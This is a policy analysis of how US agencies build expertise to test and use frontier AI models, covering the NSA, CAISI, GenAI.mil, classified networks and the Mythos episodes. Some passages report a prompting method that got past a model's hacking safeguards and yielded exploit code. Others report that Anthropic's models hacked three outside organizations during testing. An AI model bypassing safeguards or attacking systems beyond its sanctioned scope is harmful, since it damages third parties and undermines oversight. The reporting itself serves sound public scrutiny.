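DIU's Thunderforge project uses generative AI to help commands plan military operations. The unit arranged to demonstrate prototypes at major exercises in the Pacific and Europe. An exercise can show whether planners work faster and find the plans sensible, but it is much less likely to reveal a rare mistake that looks convincing. The results may also no longer hold once the supplier switches to a newer model.

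Model testing needs good software engineers to build the test environment, run thousands of trials and keep accurate records. DIU and the software factories are sensible places to find them. Agencies will mostly have to look elsewhere for the people who decide what to test and who can tell a model's real limits from the effects of a badly designed trial.

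## What the intelligence agencies and government model testers have built

The NSA and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, are the government's best candidates for judging frontier models. If they have enough skilled testers, other agencies could ask them for help instead of hiring their own researchers. By 2026 both were working with frontier models, and officials in Washington were arguing over which should be in charge.

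### AI staff at four intelligence agencies

The CIA, the NSA, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) don't seem to publish how many AI specialists they employ or hire each year. In public, their leaders talk mostly about training and tools.

At a conference in August 2026, Major General Robert Kinney of DIA described three tiers of AI training, from beginner to top level. AFCEA's *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future* reports that his team was partway through a 90-day push to build an AI platform for the agency, including a gateway called ChatDIA. Kinney expects analysts to build their own AI agents one day. People who build an agent tend to learn where it goes wrong, so this could give DIA many skilled users and some engineers. But it probably won't teach anyone how developers train frontier models.

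The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency wants recruits to arrive with AI skills and is giving its current staff new training (Novelly, 2026, *Want to join NGA?*). CIA director John Ratcliffe has said that his agency cannot wait for a risk-free way to adopt new technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). To correct course, the CIA will need staff who notice quickly when a tool is failing, and there is no public sign of how many it has.

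Recruiting seems to be hard for all of them. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told the same August conference that intelligence work in particular has trouble recruiting young technical people, who can do "the exact same work" for a contractor and see little reason to prefer a government job, and that "the mission only goes so far". An agency may therefore have contractors working as AI specialists alongside its own staff, and a count of its civil servants would miss them.

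The NSA has the best technical reputation of the four. In May 2026 Representative Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat, called it the place "where our real computational brains are", Defense One reported. VandeHei (2026) reports in the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that tens of thousands of military personnel, civilians and contractors work in the compound around its Maryland headquarters. But most of them probably don't test AI, and any count of those who do is secret.

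### The June order and the NSA

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, made the NSA's director the government's main judge of how well AI models can hack. The director decides which models count as covered frontier models, after consulting the national cyber director and other officials. The NSA, the Treasury and CISA had 60 days to create the classified benchmark for those decisions, which is a fixed set of tests.

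A developer can ask whether a model still in development would count. If it does, and the developer agrees to the 30-day early access, the two sides can jointly choose which trusted partners get the model next. This is meant to let companies that run power grids or banks, for example, find and repair weaknesses in their software before hackers get the same model. The order expressly rules out any mandatory license or approval for releasing a model.

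An earlier draft gave the government 90 days. Trump refused to sign it, and his adviser David Sacks said the shorter 30-day period would let companies take part without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. Hiring takes longer than 30 days, so anyone the NSA needs for a test must already be on staff, with a clearance and working tools, when the model arrives.

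Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objects that developers cannot refuse the label, though they can decline to hand over a model, and that they cannot see or contest the tests behind it. The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate" but does not require them to.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to other gaps. Major developers might not take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and 30 days might be too short to find the dangers. The order also provided no new money and did not make clear what resources the benchmark would need or who should do the technical work.

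On August 27, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* notes that "access" could mean using a model through a company's own service, running a copy on government computers, or receiving one for security tests. The type of access matters to a tester because someone using a company's service sees only the model's answers, usually with the safeguards on, and the company may be able to see the questions. Kosiba did not say whether any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model.

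"All" also overstates the program's scope. In August the White House told developers that the program would leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The NSA can test those without permission, but only after their public release.

Even skilled NSA staff can lose a closed model they need, because access depends on decisions the agency does not control. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The limits arose from a dispute over export controls between Anthropic and the administration, which later lifted them.

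By December, VandeHei described something close to "a secret regulatory regime", in which the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and the administration had rejected or pulled back several of them. If that is right, the voluntary program has become partly compulsory in practice. VandeHei doesn't name the models or describe the tests, so readers can't tell whether the NSA's findings led to those decisions.

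### What CAISI has done

CAISI had roughly 30 staff in the summer of 2026. Its regular budget is $10 million a year, but a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, split over two years, gave it about $15 million to spend in 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes its technical talent as among the strongest in Washington. Its head of AI safety at the time was Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment, which means making models behave as their developers intend. CAISI has evidently recruited at least one person with the scarcest kind of expertise, despite government pay.

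On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after release, including in classified settings. By the time of the announcement, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased leading models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

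Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with reduced or removed safeguards. These versions help testers because a model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still be able to do so. Testers who see only the refusal cannot tell how dangerous the model would be if someone got around its safeguards.

CAISI also leads the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts who help with its evaluations and comment on them. The founding members came from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the taskforce had members from more than 10 agencies as of May 2026. This arrangement is the best public example of one small team serving much of the government. The taskforce pairs CAISI's testers with specialists who can tell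 whether a result is dangerous.

CAISI's 40 evaluations show that it can test models regularly, but they are little evidence of how well it tests them. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and its public version, Fable, list several weaknesses found by Britain's AI Security Institute and none found by CAISI. The British institute has more than three times the staff, so it would be expected to find more. CAISI may also have reported problems that the companies didn't publish, and both companies had credited it with useful findings in September 2025.

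### Three directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that while Burns was still being hired, the department replaced him with Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. A department official said only that it had decided to go in a different direction. Transformer reports that the White House removed Burns four days into the job, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic.

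Burns had the background that agencies say they cannot find, and he was willing to take the job. Neither pay nor a slow clearance kept him out. If he was kept out because he had worked at Anthropic, other researchers there will have noticed. They make up a large share of the few people who have trained frontier models.

Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that Fall resigned after three months and that Arvind Raman, who heads CAISI's parent institute, NIST, also became acting director. CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

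The White House had meanwhile restricted how CAISI could use its expertise. Gold reports in CNN's *‘It feels like early COVID’* that CAISI deleted the May announcement from its website after a few days, at the White House's request, because the announcement would conflict with the coming executive order. Officials also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies.

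In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government put the order into effect, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Some officials complained that the order was giving a new group work that CAISI already did. CAISI was still supposed to test models and work with other agencies, which is hard to reconcile with keeping it out of their meetings. The two reports may describe different times, or different officials may have given different instructions.

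In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials of the center, which had by then become CAISSI, to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. The White House's reason was trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics in that story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), feared that officials could soften or bury findings to please the technology industry, while others thought being closer to the president might bring the center more attention and money.

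### Which body should lead

VandeHei sides with the NSA, calling it the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team the top models (attack or try to misuse them to find their weaknesses) and handle a sudden encryption crisis. The claim is plausible for encryption, since codebreaking is one of the NSA's main jobs. But it is wrong about red-teaming, because CAISI has tested unreleased frontier models for years, while the NSA has no public record of such tests. VandeHei also reports that the developers told both the NSA and CAISI about their recent advances in the mathematics of encryption, which suggests that the companies take CAISI seriously too.

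Officials on the other side told CNN that CAISI was the only agency properly staffed for the job. That claim is equally hard to accept, because CAISI has about 30 people to cover every developer and every kind of danger. Both claims come largely from unnamed people involved in the dispute over who gets the work.

The NSA has good reason to keep hacking tests secret. A test good enough to measure a frontier model may contain methods that an enemy could use, and a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass or fail. But some officials told CNN that the NSA's rules for sensitive information would also complicate testing. An agency whose staff lack clearances could not read the results. In autumn 2026 the administration also declined to give a nonprofit key documents about the testing program, despite an earlier agreement to settle a lawsuit over them, according to The Information's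 *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

When test results are kept secret, businesses and small agencies lose information they could use to choose a model. CAISI found security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and published the results, which anyone considering those models could read for free. In a June letter to the White House, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, cited those evaluations, praised the NSA's cyber expertise, and asked that CAISI be allowed to keep publishing where possible and work alongside the NSA (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The government could keep the test questions and the most dangerous results secret and still publish the rest.

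Neither body is fully independent. CAISI still needs the developers' goodwill, and it now answers at least informally to the White House. The NSA wants to use the models it judges. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reports that the agency has been trying out versions of Mythos to test the defenses of US military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. An agency that values a model's hacking skills might be slow to tell the developer how to limit them. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but there probably wouldn't be any, because the tests are secret.

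The strongest argument against giving the NSA the whole job is that hacking is only one of the dangers. Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, points out that the NSA does not specialize in biological or chemical weapons, and that no single agency has all the necessary knowledge. The June order's benchmark also considers only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone grow a dangerous virus would not count as a covered frontier model. TRAINS already brings in some of the missing specialists, so it makes sense for the NSA to lead on cyber and encryption and for CAISI to organize the rest.

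That would be enough expertise for most agencies if they could reach it. But concentrating it means a single order can cut off everyone who depends on the center, as the ban on interagency meetings showed.

Decision-makers also have to use the advice. In June, the Commerce Department's export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before. Its findings had little effect on the decision, according to Transformer, which describes a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Having more testers would hardly have given the findings more influence.

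Congress has considered several remedies. One bill would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed, and a broader draft bill would authorize $100 million. Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, Defense or State Department, because the Commerce Department's duty to promote business can conflict with safety. A legal mandate would probably help most, since it would make the center harder to silence and make it less risky for the next researcher to leave a frontier developer for a job there.

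## Whether classification keeps staff away from the models

Most national security staff will never test a model for the NSA or CAISI, so they learn what models can do mainly by using them. But many work on computers that can't reach the internet, in rooms where they can't bring a phone.

Staff sometimes can't use a model at work because classification rules forbid putting their information into it. But the model may also not have security approval yet, or officials may be reluctant to let people use something the rules already allow. All three happened in 2026, and some of the longest waits were on unclassified networks, where classification can't be the reason.

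### What the secrecy rules forbid

The Department of Defense keeps information on separate networks according to how secret it is. Sensitive but unclassified work has one network, secret material has another (SIPRNet), and top secret intelligence has a third (JWICS). The most closely guarded programs have their own networks. A chatbot has to be installed separately on each network.

Officials also have to authorize the cloud service at each level. The department uses a scale of "Impact Levels". IL5 covers sensitive unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). IL6 covers secret data, and IL7 is, according to Breaking Defense (2026), a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. Intelligence agencies apply their own standard, and civilian agencies use a program called FedRAMP for unclassified cloud services. According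 to Microsoft (2025), its service for running OpenAI models got FedRAMP "high" approval in September 2024 and approvals for secret and top secret data in early 2025.

A secret cloud is physically separate too. Carahsoft's *Technical Comparison & Benefits*, a reseller's guide to Microsoft's government clouds, describes one with no link to the internet, housed in specially accredited buildings in the continental United States and run only by people with clearances. A developer therefore can't release a new model there the way it does for the public. Someone has to carry the model in, and the secret cloud needs enough chips to run it.

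The security case for these restrictions is strong. William Chappell, a Microsoft executive, told DefenseScoop (*Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use*, 2024) that a system connected to the internet must always be defended against people probing it. He also told Bloomberg, as Quartz reported (2024), that a model should not learn from officials' questions and then reveal them. A question can be as sensitive as a document, since an analyst who asks a commercial chatbot about a particular submarine base has sent the company's servers information about which base interests the United States.

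The ban on phones in secure rooms has a similar justification. A phone has a microphone, a camera and a radio, so a foreign intelligence service that hacked it could record everything said nearby. But under the ban, an analyst who wants to try the newest public model on a harmless question has to leave the room, and probably won't do so often.

Overclassification makes these rules more of an obstacle, because it moves work to networks with fewer models. The Pentagon seems to accept that its procedures need fixing. In an October memo, it blamed outdated classification and declassification procedures for "dysfunction" and launched a trial of AI to help manage them (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, 2026).

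### From public release to a secret network

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 to the public on December 11, 2025. Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure* (2026) says the model became available in the company's secret and top secret clouds on January 15, 2026. The 35-day gap was far shorter than before.

| Model | Public release | Government cloud | Available there | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
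| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Top secret, awaiting approval for use | May 2024 | 14 months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Top secret | January 2025 | 8 months |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Secret and top secret | January 2026 | Just over 1 month |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | Unclassified | September 2026 | 2 months |

Microsoft probably got faster because it already had approval for the service and could add a model without repeating the approval process. It had also installed newer Nvidia chips in both clouds that December.

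GPT-5.2 may have been the best case, though. GPT-5.6 became public on July 9. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) describes it as the first release to go through a government access process. A few officials had therefore dealt with the model before the public could. Civilian agencies could buy it in August as part of ChatGPT Enterprise, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026). The model reached Microsoft's unclassified government cloud on September 9, but Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026) doesn't mention its secret clouds.

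*Azure Government*, Microsoft's running list of announcements, also lists no model after GPT-5.2 for the company's secret clouds. Unless Microsoft added another without announcing it, the best OpenAI model in those clouds in September was nine months old and at least one public release behind. But OpenAI has other routes into the Pentagon, so some classified users may have had a newer model.

Hegseth's January strategy for the Department of War set a target of deploying new models within 30 days of public release, and directed the CDAO to make this a main criterion for buying models. GPT-5.2 missed the target by five days, and GPT-5.6 took about twice as long to reach even the unclassified cloud. Once Microsoft offers a model, an office still needs a contract and an approved application before its staff can use it. The strategy lists these authorizations among the "blockers" to remove, and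 creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law.

Some of that checking is worth the delay, because one mistake in setting up a service with a million users can expose all of their data. Approving the service once and then adding models quickly is a sensible compromise, but a new model may fail in ways that nobody checked for when approving the old one.

### GenAI.mil

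The GenAI.mil platform is for sensitive unclassified work, and by 2026 most of the department's staff had been able to use a frontier model through it. When the Trump administration took office, roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI, mainly on models built in-house. A senior official said at a conference that 1.7 million of about 3 million people had tried GenAI.mil by September 2026, and he thought about half a million used it nearly every day (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

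These counts are rough. The same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure larger than the official's total, so the two figures must measure different things. According to the CDAO, when the platform passed one million users earlier in the year, its users had entered nearly 40 million prompts. That is about 40 each, enough to become familiar with a chatbot but not much more.

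Google's Gemini was the only commercial model on GenAI.mil for almost nine months. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced ChatGPT's addition on February 9. In June, the company expected it to arrive the following month (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived on August 31 "after months of security testing" (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*), and Grok joined the platform too. Secrecy rules can't explain the wait of nearly seven months, because the tool handles no secrets. Security testing probably accounts for much of the delay, though contract terms and engineering may have added to it.

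It isn't clear which versions of ChatGPT and Grok the platform offers, so outsiders can't tell how far they lag behind the public ones. The platform's versions can also do less. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil can't read the official's inbox and has no API, which would let programs send requests to a model. The same official complained of being unable to build agents, but the War Department said in May that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of them. Both may be right if most of those agents are saved chatbot instructions and the official wanted agents that could act on email and files.

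### What people can use on classified networks

In its January strategy, the department promised GenAI.mil "at all classification levels". In May it announced agreements with eight companies (SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle) to put their technology on its secret and more highly classified networks. Some of these companies mainly supply chips or cloud computing. The department said in the announcement that the companies "will provide resources" to deploy their products. In late September, the senior official at Harper's conference still said the department was going to spread frontier models on SIPRNet and JWICS.

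Users of the Maven Smart System already had ChatGPT and Grok on those networks, so he can't have meant that the networks had no models. Access on classified networks in 2026 seems to have depended on which system a person's job involved. A targeting officer with a Maven account could use a frontier model on secret data, while a planner without one might have to do the unclassified part of a task on GenAI.mil and the rest by hand.

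Intelligence agencies apparently had better access to the models. In April an administration official told Axios that all of them used Anthropic's models (*Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026). The claim comes from a single anonymous source and doesn't show how many analysts in each agency had an account.

### Waiting for Mythos

Civilian agencies had trouble getting access to Anthropic's Mythos mostly because the company was cautious about the model's hacking skills. In April 2026, Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations. The NSA had it, but according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), CISA did not.

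Late that month, Axios reported that the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies adopt Mythos even though the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. In June, agencies' technology chiefs were still waiting for the guidance. Five people familiar with the matter spoke to Nextgov/FCW for Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026). Some complained that they couldn't get the model, and others that nobody had explained how to use it to scan their networks. One described a "general prohibition" on further dealings with Anthropic and blamed the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cyber policy office. Another said the office had sometimes lobbied for wider access, and that complaints varied between agencies.

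There was a security case for limiting access to Mythos. When Anthropic wanted to expand access to about 120 organizations, the White House worried about misuse and about whether the company had enough computing power to serve them without slowing the government's own work, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The rollout had already had a security breach. An agency also needs people who can confirm each flaw the model finds and decide what to do about it, which is why one of the five said access was no "magical silver bullet".

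None of this justifies leaving the technology chiefs without instructions. Telling them when to expect access and what to prepare would have required no computing power, and they could have spent the spring deciding which systems to scan first. Several turned to private companies for help instead.

### Section 6603

Congress has separately addressed who checks a public model once it is on a classified network. Section 6603 of the 2026 defense authorization act, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, requires the Director of National Intelligence to apply the intelligence agencies' AI policies to such models "to the greatest extent possible". An agency therefore can't treat a chatbot as safe merely because the public uses it widely.

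The intelligence agencies' chief AI officer, or another official the director names, must also set testing standards for performance, safety, fairness, lawfulness and several other qualities, with stricter standards where the risk is greater. The chief AI officer must define a secure computing environment in which agencies can test a model before they buy it. That provision is the most useful for building expertise, since it would let staff try a model on realistic secret problems.

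The section sets no deadline for the standards and provides no money. The uses it names are machine translation and object detection and recognition, which are older and easier to score than an agent's work on a long task. It bars intelligence officials from telling a supplier to make a model favor a particular viewpoint. It applies only to the intelligence community, so it covers the NSA but not GenAI.mil or a combat command.

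NSPM-11, a White House memorandum of June 2026, gave defense and intelligence leaders 120 days to change their buying procedures in order to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence had the same 120 days to submit standard testing methods for national security AI. The memorandum also calls for an AI test range, if Congress funds it.

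### Chatting with a model and evaluating it

Daily use teaches people things that a course can't. One official told Vincent that his or her team must run a product through AI at least once before bringing it in, partly "to force that learning". Someone who does this for a year will know which tasks a model does well and what its mistakes tend to look like. With half a million daily users, the department may have many such skilled users.

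But a user has a poor idea of how often the model is wrong. Suppose it gets 5% of an analyst's questions wrong. An analyst who carefully checks ten answers has a 60% chance of finding no mistakes. A tester who ran 500 similar questions with known answers would expect about 25 mistakes, and could say with fair confidence that the true rate was between 3% and 7%. The tester could then run the same questions on the next version to find out whether it made fewer mistakes or only sounded more convincing.

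GenAI.mil has no API, which affects testers more than anyone else because they would have to type a 500-question test into a chat window by hand. Engineers with access to Microsoft's secret clouds can write programs that call the model, so their main obstacle to a good evaluation is finding someone who knows how to design one.

Safeguards also limit what users can learn about the models. Under its agreement for classified work, OpenAI runs its own safety systems around the model and doesn't supply versions without guardrails. This is a reasonable precaution against misuse, but when the model refuses a request, analysts can't see what it would have done without the safeguards, whereas CAISI's testers often can.

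Under the January strategy, the CDAO must measure how much people use AI systems and how much the systems help their missions, and base future funding mainly on those figures. Usage is much easier to measure than mission benefit, but a popular tool can still be wrong 5% of the time. The department would learn more if it asked daily users to save the answers that turned out to be wrong. Testers could turn these into questions for the next model, based on work that most testers have never done.

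## What officials learn from companies, and how it affects threat assessment

Staff who use GenAI.mil learn about models that anyone can already buy. Officials who want to know what the next model will do mostly have to ask the company training it, unless they work at one of the few agencies that test early versions. An agency's estimate of a threat, such as how soon criminals could use AI to break into a water utility, may therefore depend on a developer's description of its own product.

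### Briefings, demonstrations and warnings

Companies share some of this information in private briefings. In April 2026 an Anthropic official told Axios that the company had briefed CISA and the Commerce Department on what its Mythos model could do. CISA couldn't use the model at the time, so its staff had to rely on the company's account when planning how to defend civilian networks.

The News International's *It's scary* (2026), which relays an interview with Punchbowl News, describes a demonstration that Anthropic held behind closed doors for Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee. The company told its Mythos model to find a flaw in a banking system and withdraw money from accounts. Mythos did so, then found and repaired the same flaw. Garbarino said afterwards that Congress should act but that he didn't know how, and that 95% of his colleagues didn't understand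 what was going on. The story doesn't describe the banking system, which was presumably a mock-up. A real bank would also have had staff watching for unusual transfers.

Companies publish test results too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers had used Mythos to find better attacks on HAWK, a newer method for signing digital documents, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. Published results are the most useful source for an agency without its own testers, because outside experts can check them for mistakes, although the company still chooses what to publish.

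In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies publicly warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Other warnings concern foreign rivals. In a joint statement with OpenAI in December, Anthropic (2026) pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs". Officials who want to know how far behind the foreign labs are will need a source with better access to those labs.

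### Why officials listen, and what the companies want

The companies justify these briefings by saying that nobody else has the information. A developer can study a new model for weeks before any outsider sees it. In their joint statement, the two companies said they test unreleased models for the ability to break encryption because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Without a briefing, an agency might learn of a new hacking ability only when criminals started to use it.

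The companies also have a commercial interest in how their audience responds. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how hard it was for them to convince investors that business was growing fast while assuring governments that their models weren't unacceptably risky. A frightening demonstration followed by a successful repair helps with both. Some signatories of the August letter sell cybersecurity products, so its warning may also bring them customers.

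A company's warning about rivals is often also an argument against regulation. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, interprets the December statement partly as a reply to people who wanted to stop American AI companies from researching codebreaking. The companies may still be right, since a ban would not apply to a laboratory in China. But an official who hears the warning should ask for evidence about that laboratory.

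Companies also have reasons to hold back bad news, especially before a share offering, so officials can hear too much about a model's capabilities and too little about its misbehavior.

### How a true demonstration can mislead

Suppose a model can break into a certain kind of system in 20% of its tries, and each try is independent. The chance that ten tries all fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the chance of at least one success is about 89%. If the company shows officials only a successful try, they see a real result but learn almost nothing about how reliable the model is.

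| Success rate per try | Chance of at least one success in 10 tries | Chance that 3 tries all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 86% |
| 20% | 89% | 51% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 13% |
| 80% | More than 99.9% | 1% |

Suppose an official initially thinks a model is equally likely to have a success rate of 20% or 80%. After watching one success that the company picked from ten tries, the official should raise the probability of the higher rate from 50% to only 53%. If the official had instead watched a single fresh try succeed, with no others hidden, that probability should rise to 80%. Asking how many times the company ran the model therefore improves the assessment more than watching a second impressive video.

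The right-hand column of the table shows the opposite mistake. A skeptical official who tries the model with a 20% success rate three times will see only failures about half the time, and may conclude that the company exaggerated. That could be dangerous, because a hacker who can retry easily without setting off an alarm has a 99% chance of getting in within 20 tries. A spy who gets only one chance at a target would want much better odds. Judging whether a 20% success rate is alarming or close to useless therefore requires knowledge of the operation as well as the model.

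A demonstration of one model also doesn't show officials whether other models can do the same thing. If last year's models can, restricting the new one will achieve very little. If none of them can, the agency may have only a few months before competitors catch up. An engineer with access to several models could often find out in a day by giving them all the same task.

Officials get some information late because the company doesn't have it yet. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three outside organizations during tests, which it learned only by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). A company representative who briefed the government before that review could have been honest and still led officials to underestimate the risk.

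Threat assessments can also count one source twice. In June, intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned about AI-powered attacks on advanced systems, saying "The timeline is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. The companies' August letter gave a similar timeline. If the agencies relied heavily on company briefings, the two warnings are closer to one forecast than to two independent ones. The agencies had some evidence of their own, since the NSA was using Mythos by then, but the statement named no AI company, so outsiders can't tell how much weight the agencies gave that evidence.

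### The claim that Mythos "broke into" classified systems

Claims also lose detail as people repeat them. In the first half of 2026, US intelligence agencies tried Mythos on their classified systems through Project Glasswing, an Anthropic program that lets vetted organizations use the model to look for flaws in important software. General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and US Cyber Command, privately told Senator Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, about the results. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on June 11, Warner said that, according to Rudd, the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". Warner was arguing for mandatory tests of frontier models before release.

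The Economist printed the quotation a few days later, and by the weekend of June 20 it had spread widely on social media. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems* changed "our" systems to the NSA's, and its headline linked the test to that month's export controls on Mythos, which had a different cause. *Mythos broke into all US NSA classified systems in hours* (Mishra, 2026), on the news app Inshorts, then dropped the word "almost" and also called the result a "breach". Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* reports that some users went further and wrote that the NSA had confirmed a breach, although the agency had confirmed nothing.

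IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* recounts that Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, tried to correct the story on June 21. He thought it would be a mistake to read the quotation literally, because the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions. He added that he should have included caveats.

Two days later, an anonymous US official gave the Associated Press a more modest account, which KIRO 7 carried as *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment.

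A foreign hacker who knew about a flaw in a secret network would still need a way to reach it, because these networks have no link to the internet. The testers presumably started with access that an enemy would have to spend months trying to get.

Outsiders can't tell who left out the detail. Rudd may have given Warner a careful account that Warner shortened, or Rudd may have shortened it himself. Rudd's dramatic version may also be right, and the anonymous official may have been playing it down to reassure people. Nobody has published how many systems the agencies tested, what access Mythos had at the start, how much the human testers helped, or how long the same testers would have needed without it. Even one of those facts would have made Warner's sentence far more useful to the other senators. For example, "hours" is a huge change if the agencies' own experts normally take six weeks to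 get into the same networks, but not if they normally take a day.

People who learn from the correction that the NSA wasn't hacked could easily make a different mistake and decide that the whole story was hype. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) mentions that Britain's AI Security Institute had found Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offense than any model it had tested before. That finding got much less attention than Warner's remark, although it comes from an independent tester and compares Mythos with other models.

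### The June export controls

On June 9, 2026, a week after President Trump's order on frontier models, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards against hacking, and limited Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, to vetted partners.

Amazon researchers then found a prompting method that bypassed part of Fable's safeguards. Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, so the warning reached the government through a cabinet member's office rather than through its testers. Bessent doesn't oversee AI testing, but companies trust him, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*.

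On Friday, June 12, officials called Anthropic several times, and the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government didn't publish the order or its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department most likely used a 2018 law that lets it tell a company privately that it needs an export license. The department regularly sends such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but it had never used one so broadly.

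Security experts objected within a day. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, had read Amazon's findings after Anthropic showed her the paper. She wrote that the researchers had asked for the kind of help that defenders need and that "It's not a jailbreak" (Ma, 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*). She wasn't a randomly chosen reviewer, but her reputation depends on getting such things right. More than 100 security experts and executives later wrote to the administration, asking it to lift the order. They called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and argued that taking them away would hurt defenders more than attackers.

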